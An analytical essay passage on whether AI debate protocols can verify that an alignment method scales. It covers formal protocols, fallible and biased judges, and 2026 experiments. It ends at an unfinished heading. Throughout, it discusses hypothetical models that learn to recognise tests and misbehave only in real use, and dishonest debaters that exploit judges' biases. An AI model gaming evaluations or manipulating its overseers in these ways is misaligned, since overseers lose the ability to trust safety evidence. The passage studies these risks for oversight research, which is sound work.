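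A claim can move from one row to another. Carlsmith notes that researchers could at first only argue about deceptive AI, but can now test several of the old hypotheses because models have become capable enough. Version (a) will also become more of an experimental question as labs approach level C, but a lab deciding whether to train a model at that level cannot wait for the results. Carlsmith also considers the full case for a system's safety partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different pieces of evidence into one risk estimate.

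### Ending a debate with an experiment

A defender of debate can reply that the last step need not be an opinion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the participants put questions to a black box, which mainly stands for human judgement but can also stand for search results, observations from a camera or sensor, or the output of other software. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) similarly gives an external database, such as the web, as an example of such a box. By the same reasoning, the box could stand for a laboratory. Two debaters could then narrow their disagreement to the result of one experiment, and the judge could have somebody run it.

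For example, Alice says that the agenda's method keeps harmful misbehaviour below one task in a thousand in a model the lab already has. Bob says the method has only taught the model to recognise the lab's tests. They narrow the dispute to whether the rate would stay that low if the lab removed every sign of testing. The lab then runs 3,000 randomly chosen tasks with those signs removed. If the true rate were one in a thousand or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most about 5%, so seeing none would support Alice fairly well. If the model fails 60 times, Bob wins. Either way, the lab has run only one of the experiments that the debaters might have asked for.

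In the mathematical argument, an oracle answers every query in a single step. A real laboratory can answer only queries about things it can build, afford and safely try. The debaters also have to know roughly what the answer will be. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' account of training, the judge gets real answers from the oracle, while the debaters predict them from what they have learned. If neither debater can predict the result of an experiment, the honest one does not know which side to defend. The experiment reveals the answer only after both have made their claims, and the debate has just helped to choose which experiment to run. That is still useful, since a lab can't run every experiment it thinks of.

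Debaters may also know things they can't turn into an experiment. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where research taste may be hard to defend with a deductive argument. Alice may have correctly learned from thousands of training runs that methods like this one tend to break, but she can't reveal that to the judge as she could reveal a pixel.

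### From tested models to untested ones

Experiments can still settle a good deal of the scaling claim, including how the method works on existing models and whether predictions hold for models that a lab will soon train and can safely test. Carlsmith proposes checking methods like debate on events that happened after an AI's training data ends, so that researchers can find out the answer but the AI has not seen it. He also suggests testing extrapolation itself. Researchers who can evaluate physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3, can train a model on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. For an alignment agenda, researchers could ask debaters to predict how the method will do at each new level of capability, and record how often they are right. An agenda whose supporters had made several correct predictions would deserve more confidence than one that nobody had tested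 in this way.

But the next extrapolation may differ from all the earlier ones. The method may keep misbehaviour low at every level, or only until models can reliably distinguish tests from real use, after which they start to misbehave in real use. If no existing model can make that distinction, both hypotheses predict the same result for every experiment the lab can run today. As in the coin example, the judge can then get the same evidence whether the agenda scales or fails, so optimal debaters will produce the same verdict either way.

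The verdict can still be informative, as a forecast can, because a judge might have good reasons to think the second hypothesis unlikely. But those reasons depend on a judgement about how AI systems change as they become more capable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* says people may disagree about how much work on today's models teaches us about superhuman ones, and about whether models will change continuously. One commenter on the note was fairly optimistic because progress has been continuous so far, with smaller gaps between releases. That is some evidence, but a small general improvement might still let a model recognise tests.

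Training debaters on easier questions does not remove the need for this judgement. Bowkis and colleagues consider teaching an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the AI may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers can't directly measure whether the skill carries over to designing experiments unless they can already evaluate those experiments.

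Buhl and colleagues accept that developers cannot compare most of a debater's answers with the truth. They would instead compare the debate protocol with an imagined process in which simulated human judges decide every line of argument and counterargument. This process would take far too much computation to run, and they can only hypothesise that its answers would be mostly true. For a claim about future models, it would lack the same facts as a single debate, because working through more arguments does not reveal how an unbuilt model behaves. They also confine their proposal to low-stakes uses, in which a few mistakes do little harm and developers can correct the system with further training. A lab that relies on the scaling claim to release a much more capable model may not get the chance to make such corrections.

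## Can the claim be broken into parts that a judge can assess?

Even when a claim is precise and all the facts are available, the debaters need a way to divide it into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can decide. Every problem in PSPACE comes with such a decomposition, but most research claims don't. Formal mathematical proofs are an exception, and they show how much a good decomposition can achieve.

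### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes one of the independent checks, in which Lean's kernel, the program that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, accepted all 175,187 files. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on.

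Nobody had to understand the proof to do this. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, and it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

The proof's length was no obstacle because Lean has fixed rules for which statements imply which others, and a program can check each use of a rule. Debaters could use the same rules if the judge had no time for a full check. If Bob says there is a mistake, he and Alice can keep halving the disputed part of the proof. After 21 rounds they would have narrowed 1,484,729 declarations to one, and they could then narrow that one to a single step.

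People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a formal statement that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but vetting can be much harder for other theorems. Another recent Lean proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

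### Parts that don't add up to the whole

No comparable rules exist for arguments about alignment agendas. Suppose Alice defends version (a) of the scaling claim, that every model up to level C trained with this method rarely misbehaves. She offers three parts: the method has worked in every model so far, those models could not tell tests from real use, and larger models will learn in much the same way. Bob can accept all three and still deny the conclusion, because larger models might fail in a way nobody has thought of. Alice can fix this by adding a fourth part, that the method has no other way to fail. The four parts together imply the claim, but the fourth is about as hard to judge as the original claim.

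A logically valid decomposition is easy to find, but it may not help the judge. For example, "the agenda will scale" follows from "it will scale if interest rates rise" and "it will scale if they don't", yet neither part is easier to judge than the original claim.

Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round, which Bob can use to dispute the step from the parts to the whole. That step then becomes another claim to decompose. In the prime-counting game the step is a subtraction, which the judge can do, but in the scaling debate it is a claim about how AI systems change as they become more capable, and the debaters could argue about it for many rounds without making it simpler.

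### What experts can't spell out

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data and generalising, as when a doctor who has seen thousands of rashes recognises one at a glance. Debate is a way to check step-by-step reasoning.

They argue that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they can defend in a reasonable time with an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. Experts have concepts that laypeople lack, which make their arguments much shorter. Experts may also trust a concept from long experience without being able to derive it from simpler principles. So an honest debater can't always just tell the judge how it reached its answer. If it used an intuition as a shortcut, it has to justify the intuition or find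 a longer argument that works without it.

These longer arguments grew quickly even for physics puzzles. Barnes and Christiano drew two trees of honest arguments, and each had around 30 statements when less than half of it was filled in. A tree for a puzzle called "Three bergs" had more than 20 statements but only one branch that ended in something for the judge to decide. If the judge had been asked about one of the other statements, the honest debater would probably have lost and would have had to restructure that part of the argument. An argument about a whole research agenda would presumably need many more statements.

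Alice could try to turn the second kind of knowledge into the first. If she has seen many training runs in which methods like this one tended to break, she could tell the judge that 31 of 40 similar methods broke in larger models, and the judge could check all 40 cases. But Bob might reply that only six of the 40 are really similar, and that five of those held up. Alice's experience has largely taught her which similarities matter, and her list of cases doesn't convey that.

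Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions depend on knowledge that debate can't verify in this way. Developers would need some other reason to trust what the model had learned from its data.

### Does the judge have to understand the concepts?

An AI might also use concepts that no human judge has, which looks like a serious problem for debate. The debaters might have to teach the judge an entire subject before the judge could assess anything, and some subjects might be too hard for people however long they studied.

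A good reply to the first worry is that the judge follows only one path through the tree of arguments. Imagine a judge from the year 1800 who has to decide whether a woman in London talked to her brother in Sydney this morning. Alice says they used a telephone. Bob has to attack her case somewhere, so he denies that electricity can carry a signal. A few rounds later they are arguing about whether a compass needle moves when somebody connects a nearby wire to a battery, and the judge can watch the needle move. The judge never learns how a telephone works, but has reason to believe the rest of Alice's story because Bob could have attacked any part of it, chose this one, and can't try another after losing.

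The full tree behind such a debate can be far too large for anyone to read. It only has to exist, so it is enough if people *could* build up the concept from things they already understand, even if that took a billion years. This reply doesn't help with concepts that people could never understand. A dog can't judge a debate about quantum physics, and nobody knows whether a much more capable AI would have concepts that are similarly out of reach for us.

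The judge also has to assess whatever statement the path ends with. Irving and colleagues explore how little understanding this might require with an example from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Alice and Bob are debating a proof that is thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and they narrow the dispute down to an inference like this:

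1. The free functor from sets to groups is what category theorists call the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. Each forgetful functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements but says the fourth is false. A judge who has never heard of functors can replace the unfamiliar terms with letters. F is the L of a G, there is only one G, and each G has only one L, so there is only one F. The judge rules against Alice. She can't switch her objection to another line, because she said this was the *first* mistake.

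Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether people are good at checking inferences that contain words they don't know and whether a debater could sneak in a hidden flaw. The example gives some reason to worry, because mathematicians usually mean that left adjoints are unique "up to isomorphism", so there can be several that differ in ways category theorists ignore. A judge who has replaced the terms with letters can't tell whether "only one" means the same thing in every line. An opponent who knows category theory could point this out, but the judge would then need to understand the difference.

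Replacing words with letters works for this inference because its validity depends on its form. The validity of inferences about alignment often depends on what the words mean. Suppose Alice argues that a method will remove hidden goals that arise in ordinary training, because it removed one that researchers had planted in a model and the two kinds of goal resemble each other. If the judge replaces "resemble" with a letter, the judge can't tell whether the conclusion follows, because that depends on whether the two kinds of goal are alike in whatever respect made the method work. To assess that, the judge has to know something about hidden goals.

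Irving and colleagues thought a judge could handle unfamiliar concepts if there was a mechanical procedure for using them. But people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise, and they expected debates about such reasoning to be difficult. Following a single path saves the judge from reading the whole tree of arguments, but the path may still end at a statement that only an expert can assess.

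### Parts that remain fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answers, as with proving a theorem. They call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree, as with deciding what a research paper implies. They object that when debaters break a fuzzy research question into parts, some of the parts will be fuzzy too.

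One example is the question of how relevant a certain experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. The experiment uses a model organism, which is an AI model deliberately given a flaw. Everyone might agree about what the researchers did and measured, and still disagree about how much can be inferred from the result about an agent that wasn't deliberately given a flaw. If the judge gets this wrong, any safety assessment that cites the experiment could be wrong too.

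A decomposition of version (a) would probably contain a mixture of crisp and fuzzy parts:

| Part | How the judge could assess it | Easier than the whole claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The method kept misbehaviour below the limit in five existing models | Repeat the tests | Yes |
| The researchers' code counts misbehaviour correctly | Read the code and try it on known cases | Yes |
| The test tasks are like the tasks users will set | Compare samples of both | Probably |
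| An experiment on a model with a planted flaw is relevant to flaws that arise in training | Weigh experts' opinions, which may conflict | Unclear |
| If the method works in these models, it will work up to level C | Form a view about how models change | Hardly |

Bowkis and colleagues say that decomposition still helps when the parts are fuzzy, as long as each part is easier for people to judge correctly than the main question. For example, a judge may well be able to tell whether two sets of tasks are alike even if they can't tell whether an agenda will scale.

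This condition is demanding for debate because it applies to each part. If four parts are easy and the fifth is as hard as the original claim, a dishonest Bob will dispute the fifth, because the judge is most likely to make a mistake there. The condition also doesn't specify how to combine the answers when the parts depend on one another.

### Has anyone measured this?

Bowkis and colleagues call it "an open question" how far their condition holds for alignment research. No published experiment seems to have compared how well people judge an open-ended research claim with how well they judge its parts. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close, though both test AI judges.

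*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge one kind of fuzzy part, whether an experiment's design supports its intended claim. Each of 1,858 pairs contained an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and a version with a small change that introduced a flaw. The median change affected 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder design, and got credit only if they chose correctly in both orders of presentation. The best models did so for about 78% of pairs, against 25% for random guessing.

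That is much better than chance, but it is not reliable enough for the last step of an important debate. The score probably understates the models' ability somewhat, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models found easy, and human validation suggested that only about 86% of the pairs were valid. A dishonest debater could exploit some of the models' habits. Models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, its flaw was disclosed or it followed common practice. One model called the exclusion of certain failures "a red flag" when the sound design came first, and praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed.

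In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) asked AI judges to grade attempts to replicate research papers. They compared the judges' verdicts with experts' grades on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When Claude Opus 4.8 assessed all 116 criteria for one submission in a single call, agreement was 0.604. Splitting the criteria among separate calls raised it to 0.789, while giving the single call the same total budget as the separate ones did not help. Smaller groups weren't always better. In another comparison, agreement was 0.86 with groups of 32 criteria and 0.73 with one criterion at a time.

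Akinwande and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire for assessing bias in clinical trials. It has 22 questions and a fixed algorithm that turns the answers into an overall verdict, so medicine already has a written method for breaking at least one fuzzy question about research into parts. Asking the questions one at a time raised the weakest judge's agreement with experts from 0.340 to 0.416 but did not help the stronger judges, and no judge's agreement exceeded 0.47. Inconsistency among the experts may explain some of the low agreement. But each question still calls for a judgement about the trial's methods, and agreeing on the list of questions doesn't make those judgements easy.

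In both of these tests, somebody had already written the list. Akinwande and colleagues compared judging the parts separately with judging them together, so their results don't show whether the parts are easier to judge than an open-ended question about the whole.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a more direct test could use questions that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, or questions from finished research whose results appeared after the AI's training data ends. One group of non-experts could judge the main question while another judged its parts, and researchers could compare both groups' answers with the known ones. This should work well for questions about what an experiment found, but it will be harder for questions about the experiment's relevance, because experts may disagree about the answer and later results may not settle it.

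## What is proved when the last step is a human judgement?

However well the debaters break a claim down, someone has to judge the last statement. In their 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues fix the problem first and then choose a judge H to suit it, so the theorem doesn't prove that one judge would work for every problem.

A lab that wants to know whether an alignment agenda will scale has to rely on the judges it can hire. With a fixed judge H, optimal play gives the answer "yes" exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) is true. The questions that satisfy this formula need not be the ones whose true answer is "yes". If H accepted everything, for example, the answer would always be "yes". Similarly, if the judge is convinced that any method that worked in five models will work in a sixth, and Alice can steer the debate to that statement, she wins whether or not the method will work, even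 if both debaters play perfectly.

Developers can partly control how a judge decides by writing instructions. A person who follows the instruction to test whether 15 is prime does the job of H in the prime-counting game, whatever that person thinks about primes in general. But nobody knows how to write instructions that make a person decide correctly whether an experiment is relevant to a research agenda. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

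### Human judgement as a black box

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a black box O, which takes a question and returns "yes" or "no", so they do not have to describe how the judge thinks. M is a set of instructions that say which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. M^O(x) is the result of following those instructions on input x, with a human answering each question. The theorems treat this result as the correct answer. They show that a debate with very little human judgement can match a procedure that would use an enormous amount of it, but they do not show that the procedure would find the truth.

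This setting needs two debaters for a reason the 2018 paper did not give. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a quick judge who can toss coins can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted system, a result known as IP = PSPACE. But his proof needs the computation written out in full. Roughly, the judge converts a logical formula into a polynomial and asks for its values at random points, where a single lie would change almost all the values. A human judgement treated as a black box provides no formula for the judge to convert, so this method cannot replace the second debater.

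Suppose Alice claims that a person would answer "yes" to all of 2³⁰⁰ questions, when the person would answer "no" to exactly one. A judge who hears only from Alice could try questions at random for a lifetime without finding the exception. If Bob knows the exception, he names it, and the judge asks that one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work from 1994 showing that IP = PSPACE can be false once computations may consult a black box, but competition between debaters still works in that setting.

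Their protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of the honest debater as well as the judge's. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, and it can still beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question, and the debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole process of following the instructions, including the answer she expects from the human at each point.
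2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads the earlier entries that it depends on and checks it. If the entry is a human answer, the judge asks a person.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her entries must be wrong, and Bob can find it by following the instructions himself. If all her entries are right, there is no error for him to point out. A person answers at most one question, however long the process is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write legal contracts, where developers could show a human rater a few sentences instead of the whole document.

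The method works only for arguments that people could have checked completely with enough time. It also needs instructions, and nobody has any for deciding whether an alignment agenda will scale. In another version of the protocol, Alice writes the plan herself and justifies it, and the only fixed instructions are to check that each step of the justification is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. This is closer to a real dispute about research, but human judgement now also decides whether the plan is good.

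### Rounds that involve chance

People do not always agree on whether a study has a serious flaw. If a lab asks many raters, perhaps 75% will say yes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues model each answer as a random draw. This brings back the problem Irving and colleagues had with simulations, where a dishonest Alice could pick the random outcomes to suit herself.

The solution is that neither debater picks them. Each round goes like this:

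1. Alice states a probability p̂, her estimate of how often people would answer "yes" at this point.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If what remains is at most p̂, they record "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute p̂.

For example, suppose Alice states p̂ = 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.85. They add up to 1.47, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.47. This is below 0.75, so the debaters record "yes". The remainder is completely random as long as one of the two numbers is, because neither copy sees the other's number. Alice can therefore cheat only by misstating p̂. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with p̂. Alice wins if the two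 are close; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. Bob disputes this, and the judge sends the study to human raters. Alice wins if about three quarters of them agree that it is flawed.

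The raters have tested Alice's prediction of how raters would judge. If a study has a fatal flaw that only one rater in ten would notice, an honest Alice has to predict 0.1, and the debate will usually keep the study in the review.

There is also a problem with small errors. No practical number of raters can tell 0.75 from 0.7501, so Alice could shift every estimate slightly in her favor, and over thousands of rounds the shifts might reverse the result. The theorem excludes this by assuming a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sensitive the final answer is to the human answers. For some fixed number K and any other black box O′, it requires that

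|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

where the difference on a question is the difference in the probability of a "yes". So if no question's probability changes by more than 0.001, the probability of the final answer changes by less than 0.001 times K.

K depends on how the instructions combine the answers. Suppose they call for 1,000 human answers:

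| Rule for combining them | Approximate K |
|---|---|
| Return one answer picked at random | 1 |
| Return the majority, when people say "yes" 90% of the time | a little over 2 |
| Return "yes" only if all 1,000 are "yes", when people always say "yes" | more than 630 |

In the last case, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.999 reduces the chance of a final "yes" from 100% to 37%. An argument for an alignment agenda has this form if it fails whenever any one of its steps fails.

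### How many people does the judge have to ask?

When Bob disputes a probability, the judge collects 192d² log 100 independent answers to the question, where d is 150K rounded up and the logarithm is natural. If K = 1, then d = 150 and the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the same constants in its restatement of the protocol. At one minute per answer, one person would need about 166 years of full-time work. The number of answers grows with the square of K, so K = 10 requires about two billion and K = 632 nearly eight trillion.

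The proof requires the judge to estimate a proportion to within 1/1,200, which takes about two million answers for 98% confidence by the usual formula for opinion polls. A single debate guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Taking the majority result of 101 debates raises this to about 98%, but each debate may need its own poll. The proof's constants may be larger than necessary, as they often are in proofs of this kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the constants differ in the version they checked in Lean.

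With K fixed, the number of human answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, so an argument with a billion steps needs no more than one with a thousand. In practice, developers would train a model to predict human answers and use it instead. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers would then have to establish both that people's systematic errors are small and that the model adds few of its own. The debaters would also have to predict human opinion extremely well, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their theory may assume too much skill at this.

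A larger poll also can't correct a mistake that most people share. It only measures more precisely how many people make it. Holland and colleagues show that, in this protocol, even a correct verdict does not control what else the judge comes to believe.

### Reading a few bits of the transcript

The logarithmic bound in *Debate is efficient with your time* gives a much smaller number. It limits *debate query complexity*, the fewest bits a judge must read from the input and the transcript to decide a question correctly. The problems that satisfy this bound are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

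The proof has the debaters argue about the judge's calculation. Any fixed calculation can be drawn as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 1. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate in the judge's circuit, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are m gates, his pointer takes log₂ m bits. The judge reads the pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether the output is right for those inputs. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits in total. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can work from a lookup table of polynomial size, and PSPACE/poly allows such a table as extra fixed information.

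The paper's conclusion mentions around 20 queries for a million-bit input. This is log₂ of a million, roughly the fewest bits a judge could read if the answer depends on every bit of the input. The number of queries this method needs also depends on the size of the circuit.

The bits in the proof are matters of fact. Everybody agrees that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 should output 0, but people may well disagree about whether a test on a small model tells us anything about a large one. To apply the proof to a person's view of that question, Alice and Bob would need a circuit for the person's judgement, which nobody has. Even with one, they could establish what the person would say, but the person could still be wrong. The paper lists human value judgements as an open problem, along with opaque judges such as large language models. Its theorem therefore doesn't show that twenty fuzzy judgements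 would be enough to settle a research claim.

### When the judge makes mistakes

In all of these theorems the judge is right by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to a black box that answers some questions incorrectly.

Even a judge who rarely errs can let the wrong side win a debate. Suppose a true claim rests on 1,024 leaf statements, all true and all necessary to Alice's case, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly calling each one false. Bob argues against the claim. In each of ten rounds he chooses which half of the remaining statements to dispute, so he can take the debate to any leaf. If he chose at random, he would win only 1% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the judge is right about all 1,024 leaves is 0.99 to the power 1,024, or about 0.003%. There is almost certainly at least one error, and Bob wins if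 he can find it.

| Judge's error rate | Bob wins if he picks a leaf at random | Average number of misjudged leaves | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10.2 | 99.997% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

To hold Bob's chances to 1%, the judge would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

Alice can protect herself a little by choosing her arguments well. If the claim follows from either of two separate arguments with ten leaves each, she needs only one that the judge would get completely right. The judge has a 90% chance of getting each argument right, and a 99% chance of getting at least one right. Short arguments with backups are therefore much more reliable than one long chain. But a dishonest Alice can also choose her arguments, and can search through many bad ones for a false claim until she finds one whose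 flaw the judge would miss.

Debaters don't need to understand the judge to find these errors, because training rewards whatever wins. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that optimisation pressure concentrates AI research agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Pointing out an error to the judge doesn't always help either. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on a logic task that the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided incorrectly. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of the wrong decisions. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. Current models are much better at logic, so this failure rate is out of date, but a judge could fail in the same way on a harder question.

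### Learning from a fallible judge

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. They worry about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions, and say nobody yet knows how low the systematic error needs to be.

Lechner and colleagues model mathematically how such errors affect learning. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, suggests a yes-or-no answer to a question. The Proposer and its opponent then exchange arguments, and the judge announces which answer the arguments support. The debaters know which judges are possible but not which one they face, and nobody tells them the true answer. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false, whatever the judge announced.

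They use this model to compare debaters who cooperate with debaters who oppose each other. In one example, the judge always announces the true answer to one question, e, regardless of the arguments. The answer to each of infinitely many other questions is "no", but the Proposer can be sure of defending it only by guessing correctly which of two arguments to give. Cooperating debaters learn the answer to e the first time they hear the verdict, so they make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters can get e wrong half the time forever, even if each minimises its worst-case *regret* (roughly, the losses it could have avoided by knowing the judge). The Proposer's worst case is a long series of the other questions, where it can't avoid losing half the rounds, so guessing at random on e doesn't make its worst case worse.

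The example shows that meeting a common standard of good play doesn't guarantee that opposed debaters will learn the truth, but they may still be able to learn it. A Proposer that remembered the verdict on e would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake.

The results about misjudged rounds are more worrying. In one example, the true answer is either "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. For each question, one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge into giving the wrong verdict. The debaters can still learn the answer by arguing at random and going with the majority of past verdicts. On average they make fewer than nine mistakes, however long the game lasts. Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters argue. The judge is then right in three quarters of the other two thirds, which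 is half of all rounds. The verdicts carry no more information than coin tosses, so any debaters will get half the questions wrong forever. Although these errors come at random times, they don't cancel out, because they all favor the wrong answer.

Let d be the number of mistakes the best cooperating debaters would make with a perfect judge. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which k misjudged rounds cause mistakes on the order of k times d. If d is 20 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds, the debaters may make something like 2,000 mistakes, so a judge who is wrong 1% of the time would produce debaters who are wrong about 20% of the time. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for every example, the learner's error rate would approach 1%. Lechner and colleagues also prove that for any set of judges with a finite d, some strategy keeps the average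 number of mistakes to at most 16kd.

The lower bound is for a case designed to be hard, and real judges may be easier to learn from. In this case, only one of the 4d available arguments can convince the judge of a true claim, and the judge wrongly rejects it the first k times it comes up. The debaters therefore have to try each argument more than k times before they can rule it out. The repeated rejection is quite realistic, because a person with a bias against a sound argument may reject it every time, whereas someone who misread a sentence would probably get it right next time.

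### Would better judging help?

Irving and colleagues anticipated that people might not be good enough judges and suggested remedies such as taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, training people, and finding out which questions people can't judge. They also noted that debaters would try to influence the judge's belief bias, which helps if it is easier to reduce the bias than to increase it.

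A majority vote works well if judges make different mistakes, but it can do harm if they share a bias, and there is some evidence that they do. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as technical jargon, a logical fallacy or sheer length. The tactics moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, since the researchers instructed the debaters to use the tactics and kept only debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

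A shift of this size could reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 54% of people would judge a leaf statement correctly. A majority of 101 independent judges would then be right about 79% of the time. If a tactic lowers that share to 45.4%, the majority would be right only about 18% of the time, and a bigger panel would do worse.

Panels have helped in at least one experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of single human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, and that of human groups using weighted voting from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with the right general belief about the topic, so panel members didn't all start with the same error. For AI judges, no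 way of combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. One possible reason is that AI systems often share training data and methods, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to make their errors more alike.

Training judges requires questions with known answers, and practice on detective stories may not carry over to alignment research. In Liu and colleagues' study, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That might just mean that better judges look at physical evidence, but it would be worth testing whether telling judges to do so helps. For a claim about models that nobody has built, though, a judge has no physical evidence. If the trainers share the judges' bias, they will mark the biased answer as correct.

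Judges could also refuse questions they can't handle. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance fine and successful lies potentially disastrous, so a refusal is much better than a wrong verdict. But a biased judge usually doesn't know they are biased. Only 30% of the participants in the detective study correctly identified which side was using a tactic. Of those who did, 48% picked that side, compared with 63% of the rest, so noticing seems to help. Refusals also give Bob a way to avoid losing. If the judge refuses 5% of the 1,024 leaves in the earlier example, Bob can steer every debate to one of those 51 statements, and the true claim never gets a verdict.

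Another approach, proposed in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, is to allow for human errors in the rules of the debate. Bob could overrule the human's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set. This protects the judge from false claims, but it also makes the judge reject some true ones. Alice would lose the example with 1,024 leaves if ε were large enough for Bob to overrule even one leaf.

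According to the post, the rule is incomplete until it specifies what counts as "all questions". A person might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may end their debates on very strange questions, nearly all of which could fall within that 1%. One commenter raised a related problem, using the example of a debate about whether a certain computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all answers about programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them. The same problem seems to apply to an alignment agenda, because the questions relevant to it are surely far less than 1% of everything people ask. Alice could then never win.

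Developers could instead measure ε over the questions that debates end on. They would know what those questions are, but they would still have to find out how often people get them wrong. A commenter asked how anyone could do that without the right answers. One reply was to have teams with more expertise and time answer some of the same questions. This would reveal the judge's errors only where the experts don't make them too.

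## Can debaters with limited computing power expose a bad argument?

Even a judge who never makes mistakes depends on the debaters to bring up the right statement. When Alice gives a false count of primes, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters can compute for as long as they like, so Bob can always find it. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a debater may be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is.

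### A flaw that neither side can find

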